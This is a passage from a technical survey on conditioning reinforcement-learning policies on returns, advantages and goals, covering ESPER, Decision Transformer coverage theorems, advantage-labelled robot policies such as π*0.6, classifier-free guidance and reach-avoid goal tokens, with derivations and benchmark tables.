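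In the theory behind ESPER, Paster and colleagues originally claimed that a policy could reliably reproduce the behaviour in a requested cluster if it saw only the current state and the cluster's label. But *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gave a counterexample in a deterministic environment. An agent makes two moves, each either 0 or 1, and its first move does not affect the state it reaches. The first cluster contains the sequences 00 and 11, and the second contains 01 and 10. In both clusters each move is 0 half the time, so a policy that cannot remember its first move chooses the second at random. When asked for the first cluster, it produces a sequence from the second cluster half the time.

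Paster and colleagues accepted the point and revised their theorem. It now requires a policy with memory, and clusters that add no information about the next state once the entire history is known. Memory seems to matter little in practice, since their plain network without it matched the transformer's scores of 0.99 in Connect Four and 0.81 in 2048. Yang and colleagues also prove that, with their own method, a policy without memory can achieve an average return that matches the prediction, provided that rewards and next states depend only on the current state and action.

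ESPER also has practical weaknesses. It needs a reasonably good model of how the environment changes, and training networks against each other is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. Paster and colleagues tuned the number of clusters and the balance between the two aims separately for each task. Yang and colleagues add that ESPER does not account for chance in the rewards themselves. It can also confuse different behaviours that have the same average return, because the policy is given only the average.

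Their alternative conditions the policy directly on a learned description of the future, z, instead of a return. During training, they require z to carry no information about a reward or next state beyond what the history and current action already provide. In symbols, the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, must be zero:

MI(rₜ ; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0 and MI(sₜ₊₁ ; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0

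At test time, the program generates many candidate values of z, estimates the average return of each with a learned value function V(z), and gives the policy the one with the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues prove that V(z) equals the average return the policy will achieve if the data reflect the environment's true probabilities and training is free of error. Real networks can only approximate error-free training.

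On the problem in which no return request works, return conditioning trained on 1,000 samples favoured neither action, whereas the new method came close to the best possible result. On a slippery grid where the agent often slides sideways, the Decision Transformer was hardly better than behaviour cloning when 70% of the recorded actions were random, while the new method still performed reasonably well. However, the new method requires four additional learned components, and its prompt is less direct because z has no meaning that a user could read or type in.

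### When the data do not cover the request

When outcomes don't depend on luck, return conditioning can work exactly as intended, provided the data contain the requested return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues state the conditions in a theorem. Each episode has H steps, and each reward is between 0 and 1. Let f(s) be the return requested in state s, and J(π_f) the average return the policy achieves when given these requests. The theorem makes three assumptions.

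1. *Return coverage.* From every starting state s₁, the recorded agents earned the requested return f(s₁) with a probability of at least α.
2. *Near determinism.* In every state and for every action, the reward and next state differ from their usual values with a probability of at most ε.
3. *Consistency.* After each step, the request falls by exactly the reward received, so f(s) = r + f(s′), where s′ is the next state.

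Then a policy that has learned from unlimited data falls short of the request by no more than

E[f(s₁)] − J(π_f) ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H²

The theorem's return coverage condition excludes requests beyond anything in the records, such as the Seaquest targets in the previous section that worked at five times the best recorded score. Such requests may still succeed, depending on how the network extrapolates. Near determinism excludes gambles, although the starting state may be random. Consistency excludes changing the target partway through. The Decision Transformer's subtraction loop satisfies this condition automatically, but a program that draws a new target at every step violates it.

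If ε is zero, so is the bound, and the agent delivers the requested return exactly. To obtain the best possible policy, the user must still request the best possible return from each starting state, which is rarely known. If the environment is even slightly random, the bound weakens quickly as episodes get longer. Suppose ε = 0.001 and α = 0.05. For episodes of 10 steps, the shortfall is at most 0.001 × 22 × 100 = 2.2 out of a maximum return of 10. For 100 steps, the bound is 220, which exceeds the maximum return of 100 and is therefore uninformative. The bound describes a worst case, but some problems come within a constant factor of it. For example, if the only available action gives a reward of 1 with probability ε, an agent asked for a return of 1 falls short by 1 − ε on average, however small ε is.

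Coverage matters more when data are limited. A second theorem bounds the additional loss from imperfect training by

(C/α) H² √(2L)

where L is the remaining prediction error and C is how much more often the policy visits any state than the recorded agents did. Here α must hold in every state and not just at the start. Halving it doubles the bound, because a network with fewer examples of the requested return learns less about how to obtain it.

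The number of training episodes needed can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, even when the environment involves no chance. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe an agent that first chooses between a good branch, where each step can earn 1 point, and a poor branch, where each step can earn half a point. In the records, the probability of a return of k points is proportional to 0.1ᵏ on the good branch and 0.25ᵏ on the poor one, because the recorded agents made poor use of the good branch. A request for 3 points therefore favours the poor branch by a factor of 2.5³, or about 16. Only returns greater than half the number of steps single out the good branch, since the poor one cannot reach them. With 20 steps, such a return appears at most once in ten billion episodes. A conventional method can calculate the value of the good branch from individual steps, so it does not need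 a record of a whole successful episode.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues confirmed the danger in a less extreme setting, where a simulated moving point had to reach a region in the centre. The recorded agents wandered at random, drifting towards the top right. The experiment compared three reward functions on this data. When the reward increased steadily towards the goal, return-conditioned policies did well, though not as well as the best conventional method. They struggled when only the goal was rewarded. When a ring of negative rewards surrounded the goal, they never achieved a positive return, because a random walk that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring than in the goal.

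Datasets can lack states as well as returns, and conventional methods have more trouble with missing states. On a dataset of only 25 human demonstrations of a robotic hand turning a pen, the Decision Transformer outperformed both conventional methods in the comparison. Most of the demonstrations were good, so the dataset covered high returns well but most states poorly. With 5,000 demonstrations from an expert policy, the conventional methods' performance recovered.

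### When the best route is in pieces

An agent may fail to achieve the return it is asked for even when the environment is deterministic and the data contain every necessary step. Suppose an agent starts at A and can move to B or C, and the data contain three kinds of two-move episode.

| Recorded episode | Return |
|---|---|
| A → B → dead end | 0 |
| A → C → dead end | 0 |
| D → B → exit | 1 |

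The best route from A is through B to the exit. A conventional method can find it by learning from the third episode that B is worth 1 and passing that value back to the move from A to B. A return-conditioned policy cannot find it, because no episode from A earned 1. P(1 | A) is therefore zero, and the formula is undefined for a requested return of 1. Both moves from A always led to 0, so when the requested return is 0, the policy chooses between them in the same proportions as the recorded episodes.

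A user might ask for a reward of 0 at A, then switch to 1 if the agent reaches B. If the recorded agents chose B half the time, this succeeds half the time. But it breaks the consistency rule, and a transformer that remembers its route may fail even after reaching B. Every agent in the data that reached B from A went on to the dead end, so that history never appeared with a request for 1. Memory is therefore a disadvantage here, although the corrected theory of ESPER requires it.

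Brandfonbrener and colleagues, who use a nearly identical example, tested whether neural networks might overcome the problem by generalising. One set of recorded movements led upwards from the starting area but missed the goal, and another led to the goal from the left. A plain return-conditioned network almost matched the conventional methods, while the Decision Transformer failed completely. When the researchers added a third set that led from the start in the wrong direction, the plain network failed too. Its earlier success apparently came from following the most common behaviour until it reached a place where the return became informative.

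This seems to conflict with the random-walk result in the previous section, where the Decision Transformer did combine pieces of different walks. That probably worked because the program chose a new return at every node, in effect switching requests as in the example above. The walks also covered the small graph thoroughly, so the model rarely received a request without examples.

### Raising the request along the way

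*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of switching into a general method. At each step, the program replaces the original target with the highest return-to-go that any recorded trajectory achieved from the current state at the same point in the episode. In the example, the request is 0 at A and 1 at B. The paper proves that the resulting policy is at least as good as any policy with a consistent request.

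The proof relies on the deterministic case of the theorem by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, so the guarantee fails when outcomes depend on chance. In the gambling example, the program requests 5, the highest recorded return, and earns 0.5, whereas always requesting 1 earns 1. Fixing the problem of combining trajectories in this way therefore makes the problem of luck worse. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their policy can perform arbitrarily badly in environments with chance, and call this an open problem for the whole approach.

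Nor does the basic version fully solve the combination problem. It still has no reason to prefer B over C at A, because both moves have a recorded return of 0. Liu and colleagues therefore also propose relabelling the data. Working backwards through each trajectory, the program replaces the return-to-go at step h with

new label = rₕ + max(best label seen at the next state, new label at the next step)

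In the example, the method gives the trajectory through B a new label of 0 + 1 = 1 at A, so a request for 1 now leads to B. After H − 1 passes through the data, the method finds the best policy that the recorded actions allow, though again only if outcomes don't depend on chance. The method then closely resembles conventional reinforcement learning.

In large environments the program cannot look up the best return for each state and must predict it. Liu and colleagues use *quantile regression*, which estimates, for example, the level below which 99% of returns fall, or the closely related expectile regression. The user no longer chooses a target return but must still choose the percentage, which determines how optimistic the prediction is. In a maze where 10% of the recorded routes reached the goal, a setting of 0.95 produced a successful combination and 0.85 did not. Rarer successes required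 a higher setting.

The benchmark results show that automatic targets may add little over a well-chosen fixed one. On nine robot datasets, a plain network averaged 54.5, 58.2 and 55.9 with three fixed rules for the target, and 66.9 with targets from quantile regression. Taking the best of the three fixed targets for each dataset raises the plain network's average to 65.2. Quantile regression's remaining lead comes entirely from one dataset (HalfCheetah medium-replay, 38.7 against 15.2), and on the other eight the fixed targets are ahead by about one point on average. This comparison favors the fixed targets because they are selected after seeing the results. The main benefit of the automatic method therefore seems to be that it avoids having to search for a good target in the environment.

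### Adding a learned value function

A more powerful fix is to learn a conventional action-value function, Q(s, a), and combine it with the transformer. Liu and colleagues describe several ways to do this. The Q-learning Decision Transformer relabels the recorded returns with a learned Q-function and then trains as usual. The Q-value regularised transformer (QT) uses Q to favour valuable actions during training and to pick the return request with the highest Q-value at test time. Liu and colleagues combined QT's training method with their own way of setting the request.

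The table compares these methods on the nine robot datasets and on one medium-sized AntMaze maze, where the recorded routes run between varied locations. Liu and colleagues' versions use expectile regression.

| Method | Robot average | Medium maze |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 74.7 | 0 |
| With the best return seen from each state | 76.5 | 2.4 |
| With the best return and a Q-function | 84.8 | 50.2 |
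| QT | 89.8 | 59.3 |

Changing the request improved the scores only slightly, but adding a Q-function made a large difference, especially in the maze, where the agent has to combine pieces of different routes. The theoretical ability to combine trajectories helped little in practice there without learned values. Because the Q-function also affects how the policy is trained, most of the gain is evidence for better training, not better prompts. A goal prompt may achieve something similar with less computation, since the plain network in the previous section scored between 58 and 67 in medium-sized mazes when conditioned on a goal.

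These gains come without the kind of guarantee that Liu and colleagues prove for their simpler method. They note that earlier extensions, including the Q-learning Decision Transformer, had no theoretical guarantee of combining trajectories, and their own theorems do not cover the version with a Q-function.

A Q-function also brings back much of the difficulty that return conditioning was meant to avoid. It learns partly from its own estimates, so its errors can compound. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe conventional deep methods as often unstable and hard to debug, and one of the two they tested sometimes struggled even with the simple moving-point task. A return-conditioned policy needs one network and one supervised loss, while these hybrids need a value function, a way to balance it against imitation and, in the version by Liu and colleagues, a separate predictor of the best return.

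The hybrids, QT and the methods of Liu and colleagues, use the prompt only to request the best return they consider achievable, and their experiments measure only how high the agent scores. Those scores don't show whether the agent would comply if a user asked for a mediocre game opponent or a robot that works at half speed. Among the repairs described here, only ESPER was tested on how closely the average return matches the requested return across a range of requests.

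## Conditioning on how good each action is

A return label measures how good a whole stretch of behaviour is with one number. If a robot grips a shirt badly, recovers and still finishes folding it, the bad grip gets almost the same label as the moves that corrected it. An advantage label measures how good each action is separately. Kumar and colleagues preferred advantage labels to return labels in 2019, and researchers have recently built them into large robot policies.

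### Why an advantage is less noisy than a return

A recorded return-to-go depends on the action, but also on luck and every later decision in the episode. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is the difference between two averages over many episodes, so a risky action no longer looks good just because it happened to succeed.

The subtraction also removes the effect of the agent's position. On the grid, an agent next to an exit can step the wrong way and still finish with a return of −3, while an agent ten squares away that steps the right way gets −10 at best. The mistake then has the higher return, but the good move has the higher advantage, because advantage compares each move with the agent's usual result from the same square. Although a network that sees the state can in principle learn to allow for position, the user of a return prompt must still find a suitable number for each starting point.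 An advantage prompt avoids this because "better than usual" means the same everywhere.

The price is a *value function*, a network that estimates V(s). Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, trained one for a robot. Each time step costs 1 point, success ends the episode at no further cost, and failure brings a large penalty. The value of a state is therefore roughly minus the number of steps until success, and much lower where failure is likely. To grade an action, the program looks N steps ahead:

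Â = rₜ + … + rₜ₊N₋₁ + V(sₜ₊N) − V(sₜ)

Suppose the value function predicts that the robot needs 1,000 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 920. The estimated advantage is −50 − 920 + 1,000 = +30, because the robot did 80 steps' worth of work in 50. If it had dropped the shirt and the prediction had risen to 1,020, the advantage would be −70. Luck within the 50 steps still affects the estimate, but the value function's prediction, which is an average, replaces what actually happened afterwards.

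### A robot policy with a text label

Amin and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence developed the policy π∗0.6, a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and a text instruction and outputs motor commands. It combines a 4-billion-parameter language model with a smaller network, the *action expert*, that generates the movements. The value prompt is the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", which the program inserts between the instruction and the actions.

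After general training on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, the team improved the policy on each task in a loop.

1. The robot attempts the task. People mark each attempt as a success or failure, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
2. The team retrains the value function on all the data for the task so far.
3. The program estimates the advantage of every recorded action and labels it positive if the estimate exceeds a threshold. It labels all human corrections positive, on the assumption that experts correct well.
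4. The team retrains the policy to predict the recorded actions given their labels, leaving the label out at random.
5. The robot runs with the positive label and collects more data.

The threshold differs between tasks and determines how good an action must be to count as "positive". During general training, Amin and colleagues set it at the "30% percentile" of the value function's predictions for the task. This wording leaves unclear what share of actions counts as positive. O'Mahoney and Havoutis (2026), who rebuilt the method in *DistAL*, took it to mean 30% of actions.

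The tasks were making espresso with a professional machine, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes. On espresso and a wide range of laundry, training on the robot's own attempts more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with a version trained on the task only from demonstrations. The final policies succeeded in over 90% of attempts on everything except the varied laundry. In a stricter test, a T-shirt counted as folded only if its collar faced up. Two rounds of 600 attempts, without human corrections, produced a policy that succeeded 97% of the time.

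These gains come from new data and retraining as well as from the label. To isolate the label's effect, the team used the same data to train policies with two conventional methods that rely on a value function. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) weights each recorded action by its advantage during imitation, and PPO is a policy-gradient method. Both policies completed far fewer T-shirts and shorts per hour than the label-conditioned policy. The comparison favours labelling, although the AWR policy started from a model whose general training had not included labels.

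The robot always ran with the same two-word prompt, so nobody had to search for a good one. The team made all the difficult decisions, such as choosing the reward and the threshold, when labelling the data. The reported tests do not include the negative label, so they show that the method improves the robot but not that a user can adjust its performance on request.

### Strengthening the label with guidance

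Because the training sometimes omits the label, one network can act both with it and without it. This makes *classifier-free guidance* possible, a technique from image generation. It applies to diffusion and flow-matching models, which start from random noise and turn it into an image or an action over several steps. At each step of flow matching, the network predicts a velocity, v, which is the direction and distance to move. With guidance, the program makes two predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

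v = v(no label) + w × [v(label) − v(no label)]

A weight of w = 0 ignores the label, w = 1 is ordinary conditioning, and larger weights go beyond it. An older technique, classifier guidance, needed a separate network to steer the process towards the condition, as *CFG-Policy* (2026) explains. *Policy Gradient Guidance Enables Test Time Control* (2025) gives the effect on probabilities, which for a policy is

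π_w(a | s) ∝ π(a | s)¹⁻ʷ × π(a | s, label)ʷ

Suppose a robot chooses each of two grips half the time without a label, and chooses the better one 80% of the time with a positive label, which is odds of 4 to 1. A weight of 2 squares those odds to 16 to 1, or 94%, and a weight of 3 cubes them to 64 to 1, or 98%.

Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, connected this to reinforcement learning. Their method, CFGRL, rests on a theorem about policies of the form

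π_new(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) × f(A(s, a))

where f is never negative and never falls as the advantage rises. Such a policy is at least as good as π, because shifting probability towards actions with higher advantages cannot lower the average advantage in any state. Guidance with weight w produces this form, with f raised to the power w. The user can therefore choose how far to depart from the recorded behaviour after training, whereas AWR needs a new training run for each setting. The theorem assumes exact advantages and exact sampling. It also guarantees only an improvement over the original policy, so a larger w need not be better than a smaller one.

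The simplest version of CFGRL does not fit its own theory well. It labels an action 1 if its advantage is at least zero and 0 otherwise. Raising 0 or 1 to the power w changes nothing, so w should not matter. Frans and colleagues acknowledge this but found that changing w could still improve performance, so part of the benefit must come from how imperfect networks respond to guidance.

CFGRL had the best or joint best average on 13 of 17 simulated tasks when every method used the same value function, but many of the margins were small compared with the variation over four training runs. A cleaner test of guidance used goals instead of advantage labels. It needed no value function, since the chance of reaching the goal serves as the measure of quality. Ordinary goal-conditioned imitation is the same as w = 1, so raising w to 3 isolates the effect of the weight. This increased success from 4%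 to 30% in a giant maze and from 13% to 37% when a robot moved a cube using camera images, but reduced it from 46% to 41% in a maze with teleporters. Performance generally rose with w, then sometimes declined, probably because the actions had moved too far from the data.

Amin and colleagues mostly avoided large guidance weights. They warn that strong guidance can push actions to the edge of the range in the data, which makes the robot's movements aggressive, and that guidance does not affect the parts of the model that predict one token at a time. They found it easier to make the label more selective by adjusting the threshold.

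### Policies that ignore the label

A numerical advantage distinguishes a slightly useful action from an excellent one, which a yes-or-no label cannot do. But Zhou and Levine (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, found that policies trained on such numbers are often insensitive to them. When they requested a higher advantage from a modern version of Kumar and colleagues' method on 20 simulated manipulation tasks, the actions often had about the same estimated advantage as before. The success rate hardly changed as the requested advantage ranged from slightly above average to far above it.

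They used two measurements to find out why. For the first, they calculated the gradient of the loss (the direction in which training would adjust the network) twice for each batch of data, once with the true advantages and once with random ones. They then compared the two gradients using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical. For the plain policy it was close to 1, so training with random advantages would have changed the network in almost the same way.

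The second measurement concerns the finished policy. Flow-matching policies turn random noise, ε, into an action, so the action varies even when the state and label stay the same. Zhou and Levine compared this variation with the effect of the label:

ratio = E‖a(s, A₉₀, ε) − a(s, A₁₀, ε)‖² / E‖a(s, A₅₀, ε) − a(s, A₅₀, ε′)‖²

The numerator is the squared distance the action moves when the noise is fixed and the requested advantage goes from the 10th to the 90th percentile for that state. The denominator is the squared distance it moves when the request stays at the median and the noise is redrawn. For the plain policy the ratio was below one half, so even a large change in the requested advantage moved the action less than redrawing the noise did. A ratio of one half corresponds to about 0.7 in ordinary distance.

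The data is part of the cause. In continuous environments a state rarely occurs twice, so the data contains only one action for each state and no example of how a different label should change that action. The network can remove most of its error using only the state and the noise. A different architecture does not solve this. The plain policy already used the kind of network that helped in 2019, in which the condition multiplies internal signals. A transformer with more than twice as many parameters varied its actions somewhat more, but its training gradient remained insensitive to the label and its success rate was slightly lower.

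Zhou and Levine changed the training in two ways. They first gave the label its own part of the network. One network, v_ref, learns the recorded behaviour without labels, and a second learns only a correction:

v(x, t, s, y) = v_ref(x, t, s) + v_label(x, t, s, y)

Here x is the partly finished action, t is the stage of the process and y is the label. The reference network already accounts for whatever the state and noise can predict, so the correction, or *residual flow*, can reduce the error further only by using the label.

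They also supplied the missing examples by drawing seven more actions from the reference network for each recorded state and grading them with the value function. The program then rescales the eight advantages to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a label of 1 means one standard deviation better than the average for that state. This gives the policy examples of both good and bad actions for the same state. These *imagined actions* were never carried out, so their labels are only as reliable as the value function.

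Each change made the policy more sensitive to its label and more successful, and combining them worked best. The ratio rose above 1, and the estimated advantage of the actions closely followed the request. This is evidence of control over single actions, as judged by a learned value function, but it does not show that an agent asked for mediocre actions would get a mediocre result over a whole episode.

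### Matching a number and maximising it

Even a policy that obeys its label perfectly may not do what the user wants, because a request for an advantage of 1 also discourages actions with an advantage of 2. Zhou and Levine treat the label as the true advantage plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, a perfectly trained policy then follows

π(a | s, y) ∝ π(a | s) × exp(−(y − A(s, a))² / 2σ²)

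This favours actions whose advantage is close to y. The usual aim of reinforcement learning with a limit on how far the policy may depart from the data is instead *exponential tilting*:

π(a | s) × exp(A(s, a) / β)

Here a higher advantage always means a higher weight, and a smaller β strengthens this preference. In an example with three equally likely actions, the advantages are −1, 0 and 2, the requested advantage is 1, and σ = β = 1.

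| Advantage | Weight when matching 1 | Probability | Weight when tilting | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.135 | 10% | 0.37 | 4% |
| 0 | 0.607 | 45% | 1 | 11% |
| 2 | 0.607 | 45% | 7.39 | 84% |

Matching cannot distinguish the second action from the third because both are 1 away from the request. Its average advantage is 0.80, compared with 1.65 for tilting. Classifier-free guidance does not help much. A weight of 3 almost eliminates the worst action but leaves the other two at 50% each, which raises the average advantage to 0.99.

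The user could request a higher number. Asking for 2 puts 87% of the probability on the best action, and in theory asking for 5 puts nearly all of it there. But a real network is trained on few examples labeled 5 and may respond badly. When Zhou and Levine requested high numbers from their own improved policy, success fell sharply on datasets of near-expert demonstrations, which cover a narrow range of actions.

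Their solution, *contrastive guidance*, uses two moderate requests, y₊ and y₋, and amplifies the difference between them:

v = v_ref + w × [v(y₊) − v(y₋)]

The corresponding probabilities involve the ratio of two Gaussian weights. The squared advantage cancels, leaving an exponential in A with β = σ² / (w(y₊ − y₋)). In the example, let y₊ = 1, y₋ = −1 and w = ½. The weights are 0.135, 0.607 and 0.607 for a request of 1, and 1, 0.607 and 0.011 for a request of −1. Dividing the first set by the second and taking square roots gives the tilted weights, 0.37, 1 and 7.39. The policy can therefore favour the best action without receiving an extreme request.

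The derivation is exact only for finished actions and only if the policy responds correctly to both labels. In the experiments, changing σ made little difference once w was retuned, and even σ = 0 worked, although the formula does not allow it. The theory explains why the method favors better actions, but does not accurately predict how strongly a trained network will favor them.

### Results on 26 tasks

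Zhou and Levine call the three changes combined Advantage Guidance. They tested it on 20 tasks from OGBench, whose data show robots pursuing random goals, and six from OCBench, whose data resemble human demonstrations. Every method used the same value function, and each score is an average over ten training runs.

Advantage Guidance was compared with eight other methods. EDP and FQL train the policy directly to raise the value function's estimate. QGF leaves a cloned policy unchanged and pushes each action towards higher estimated value while generating it. CFGRL uses guidance with a yes-or-no label, CRR clones only the actions with positive advantages, and FAWR adapts AWR to flow matching. The other two methods use plain conditioning, one on the advantage and the other on Q(s, a), an estimate of the return. The table gives success rates in per cent for Advantage Guidance and four of the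 other methods.

| Group of tasks | Advantage Guidance | EDP | CFGRL | Plain advantage | Plain return estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cube | 94.9 | 99.0 | 84.9 | 91.8 | 27.5 |
| Two cubes | 7.9 | 5.8 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Scene | 86.0 | 73.8 | 92.9 | 91.5 | 20.5 |
| Puzzle | 79.3 | 63.8 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| One block (OCBench) | 95.9 | 79.5 | 77.9 | 73.5 | 5.5 |
| Two blocks (OCBench) | 91.4 | 84.0 | 76.5 | 61.8 | 1.6 |
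| Chamber (OCBench) | 73.3 | 54.6 | 61.8 | 46.3 | 8.7 |

On the puzzle, Advantage Guidance reached 79.3%, while none of the earlier methods based on supervised learning exceeded 3%. It also led on all six OCBench tasks. However, EDP did better with one cube, and no method worked well with two. In the scene tasks, where the robot handles several household objects, CFGRL and even the plain advantage policy did better than Advantage Guidance. Most of that gap comes from one task, on which Advantage Guidance succeeded 38% of the time and CRR 85%.

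The last two columns support the case for subtracting V(s). The return estimate in this experiment is an average, so it does not depend on the luck of a single episode. It still did worse than the advantage in every group, and far worse in all but the two-cube and puzzle tasks, where both methods nearly always failed. The plain advantage column also shows that a policy that makes little use of its label can still succeed on easier tasks, so a high success rate is poor evidence that a prompt works.

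Advantage Guidance does not always beat a simpler method, *best-of-N sampling*, which draws N actions from an ordinary cloned policy and carries out the one with the highest Q-value. On OGBench, Advantage Guidance did better when N was small but slightly worse when N was large. On OCBench, it did better for every N tested. Best-of-N needs much more computation for each action, even with N = 4. But when that computation is available and the data are varied, a good value function can be used to select among sampled actions without a prompt.

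The source of the gain also differs between the benchmarks. Using one trained policy, Zhou and Levine compared contrastive guidance with classifier-free guidance and with a single request, tuning the requested values for the two alternatives. All three performed about equally on OGBench, so the improvement there came from the training. Contrastive guidance added much only on OCBench. Its requests were always 1 and −1, but the team chose its weight w by testing several values in the environment, for each group of tasks on OGBench and for each task on OCBench. The method therefore still needs hand tuning, but of w rather than the prompt.

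### Estimating the label and delivering it

On real robots, the label may be wrong, or it may have little effect on the part of the model that generates movements. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) examined both problems in *ALIGN*. For each of two tasks, they used 100 ordinary demonstrations and 100 in which the robot made mistakes and tried again.

Methods in the style of π∗0.6 score the robot's progress at two moments, subtract one score from the other and apply a threshold to get a label. Small errors in either score can flip the label when the difference is close to the threshold. Wang and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the label directly from two camera frames. They trained it on ordinary demonstrations, counting a frame as clear progress if it came more than 30 frames after the other. Strictly speaking, the network's labels measure progress rather than advantage.

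Each method's labels were compared with human labels on separate recordings that contained deliberate mistakes. The comparison used the F1 score, which combines the share of positive labels that are correct with the share of good frames found. The direct method scored 87.5% on stacking bowls and 89.9% on hanging a key, while thresholding scored 82.5% and 88.5%.

A text label has to pass through the language model before it reaches the action expert, a problem similar to the one Zhou and Levine found. When Wang and colleagues changed only the text label, the predicted velocity changed weakly and inconsistently. They therefore added the label to the signal that every layer of the action expert receives about how far the process has advanced. The table shows success rates over 30 attempts per task.

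| Source of the label | How it reaches the policy | Stacking bowls | Hanging a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | – | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| Threshold, as in π∗0.6 | Text | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| Direct prediction | Text | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| Direct prediction | Every layer of the action expert | 90.0% | 56.7% |

The last step added six successes on one task and five on the other, and Wang and colleagues accept that the results do not establish that each of the two changes helps. The trend nevertheless suggests that natural language, though convenient, is not the most effective form for a value prompt.

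O'Mahoney and Havoutis kept the text label and changed the reward that the value function learns from. If every step carries the same penalty, a robot with a weak grip and one with a firm grip appear equally far along. Their method, DistAL, replaces this constant penalty with a measure of how unfamiliar the scene looks. An image encoder turns each camera image into a vector, and the penalty is the average distance to the ten most similar images in the policy's training data. DistAL keeps a separate, large penalty for failure because a robot could otherwise do well by staying in familiar positions and never finishing.

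The benefit depends on whether failure is visible. When two robot arms unplugged a network cable, the success rate over 50 attempts was 46% for the original policy, 72% with the usual reward and 87% with DistAL, although 87% of 50 is not a whole number. When the arms removed the lid of a pen, the success rates were 42%, 48% and 52%, and O'Mahoney and Havoutis regard the two rewards as tied. Most failures in the pen task were slips that the camera could not see. In simulation, the overall averages were 75.1%, 77.2% and 78.4%, and the difference between the two rewards was small compared with the variation between training runs.

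Advantage conditioning itself has a drawback that those averages don't show. With either reward, success rose when the experimenters changed the camera angle, but it fell from 77.8% to 64.0% when they rearranged the objects and from 76.6% to about 65% when they altered the instructions. O'Mahoney and Havoutis suggest that the last two changes require different behaviour but leave the scene looking much the same, so neither reward can show early on that the robot is doing the wrong thing.

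## Conditioning on goals, forbidden regions and written instructions

Return and advantage labels specify how good a policy's behaviour should be. A goal prompt instead specifies what the policy should achieve, such as reaching a place, avoiding an area or picking up an object. Like advantage labels, goal prompts can have little effect on what a policy does, especially when the goal is a written instruction.

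### Turning later states into goals

Suppose a recorded agent on the grid starts at (1, 1) and moves right, up and right again. It passes through (2, 1) and (2, 2) and ends at (3, 2). Hindsight relabelling turns each square the agent reached into a goal for the moves that led to it.

| Goal label | Example it provides from (1, 1) |
|---|---|
| (2, 1) | Right |
| (2, 2) | Right, up |
| (3, 2) | Right, up, right |

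With enough data, the policy follows the same formula as a return-conditioned one, with a goal g in place of the return:

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

As before, β(a | s) is how often the recorded agents chose action a in state s. P(g | s, a) is now the probability that they reached g after choosing a in s. An agent that wanders at random is more likely to reach a square if its first step is towards it, so even records of random wandering contain information about how to reach goals.

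Training with goal labels needs no reward function, so nobody has to decide which events earn points and how many. The only test is whether the agent reached the labelled state, and every example passes because its label is a state the agent reached in the recorded data.

However, the label does not distinguish good routes from bad ones. A 15-move detour counts as an example of reaching a square, just as a direct three-move route does. The label also does not distinguish skill from luck, so a route counts even if the agent slid to the square by accident.

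### What goals and returns can each express

A goal can specify one of several outcomes that earn the same reward. If two exits are both seven moves away, the user can choose between them by naming one as the goal, but not by requesting a return of −7, since both exits give that return. The user can also name a goal that nobody had in mind when the data were collected.

A return can express degrees and trade-offs, such as by specifying a faster route or combining speed and energy use in one number. It also suits tasks with no natural end state, such as running.

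Neither value prompts nor ordinary goal prompts can easily restrict the agent's route. An ordinary goal prompt specifies only the destination. With value prompts, a designer could subtract ten points whenever the agent enters a certain square, but the return combines this penalty with all the other rewards. The square is also chosen before training, so a user who later wants to forbid a different one would need new labels and a new policy.

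### Forbidden regions as extra tokens

Li and Zitnik (2025), in *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning*, put the restriction into the prompt. Their Reach-Avoid Decision Transformer (RADT) uses no returns or rewards. Its input begins with

z, avoid marker, b₁, b₂, …, bₙ, goal marker, g, end marker

and continues with the agent's states and actions. Each b is a region to avoid and g is the goal. The token z is 1 if the trajectory that follows stays out of every region and 0 if it enters one. After training, the user always sets it to 1, so this goal prompt also contains a small value prompt.

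A region can be a box, described by its lowest and highest coordinates. A box of width 2 centred on (3, 2) becomes (2, 1, 4, 3). Because each region is a separate token, the user can add or resize regions without changing the network. Two earlier methods, RbSL and AM-Lag, append the centre of each region to the state. In a maze, going from three regions to five lengthens the state from 10 numbers to 14, which requires a new network. In both methods, region size appears only in the cost function used for training, so changing the size also requires retraining.

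The training data come from an agent that moves at random. Li and Zitnik label each trajectory in hindsight:

1. Take the last state as the goal.
2. Place boxes of random size at random positions. Set z to 1 if the trajectory misses them all, and to 0 otherwise.
3. Copy the trajectory and keep drawing new boxes until z takes the other value.

Every trajectory therefore appears twice with the same actions, once as an example of avoidance and once as an example of failure. For a simulated robot arm, the program also places boxes inside bends in the trajectory, so that the arm seems to go around them.

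Two further changes encourage the model to use its prompt. It is also trained to predict whether the current state is inside a forbidden region, and a constant added to the attention scores gives the prompt tokens more weight. The extra weight helped the arm reach its goals but made no visible difference to how well it avoided forbidden regions.

### How well RADT avoids new regions

Li and Zitnik trained the arm on 2 million steps of random movement, with boxes up to 0.16 wide, then tested it on larger boxes without further training. They retrained AM-Lag, the competing method that was best at avoiding the boxes, for each size. The arm could pass through the boxes, so only its policy kept it out of them. The table shows averages over three training runs.

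| Box width | Steps inside, RADT | Steps inside, AM-Lag | Goal reached, RADT | Goal reached, AM-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 4.9% | 1.1% | 98.9% | 95.0% |
| 0.18 | 10.7% | 11.0% | 97.8% | 95.0% |
| 0.20 | 16.4% | 25.5% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
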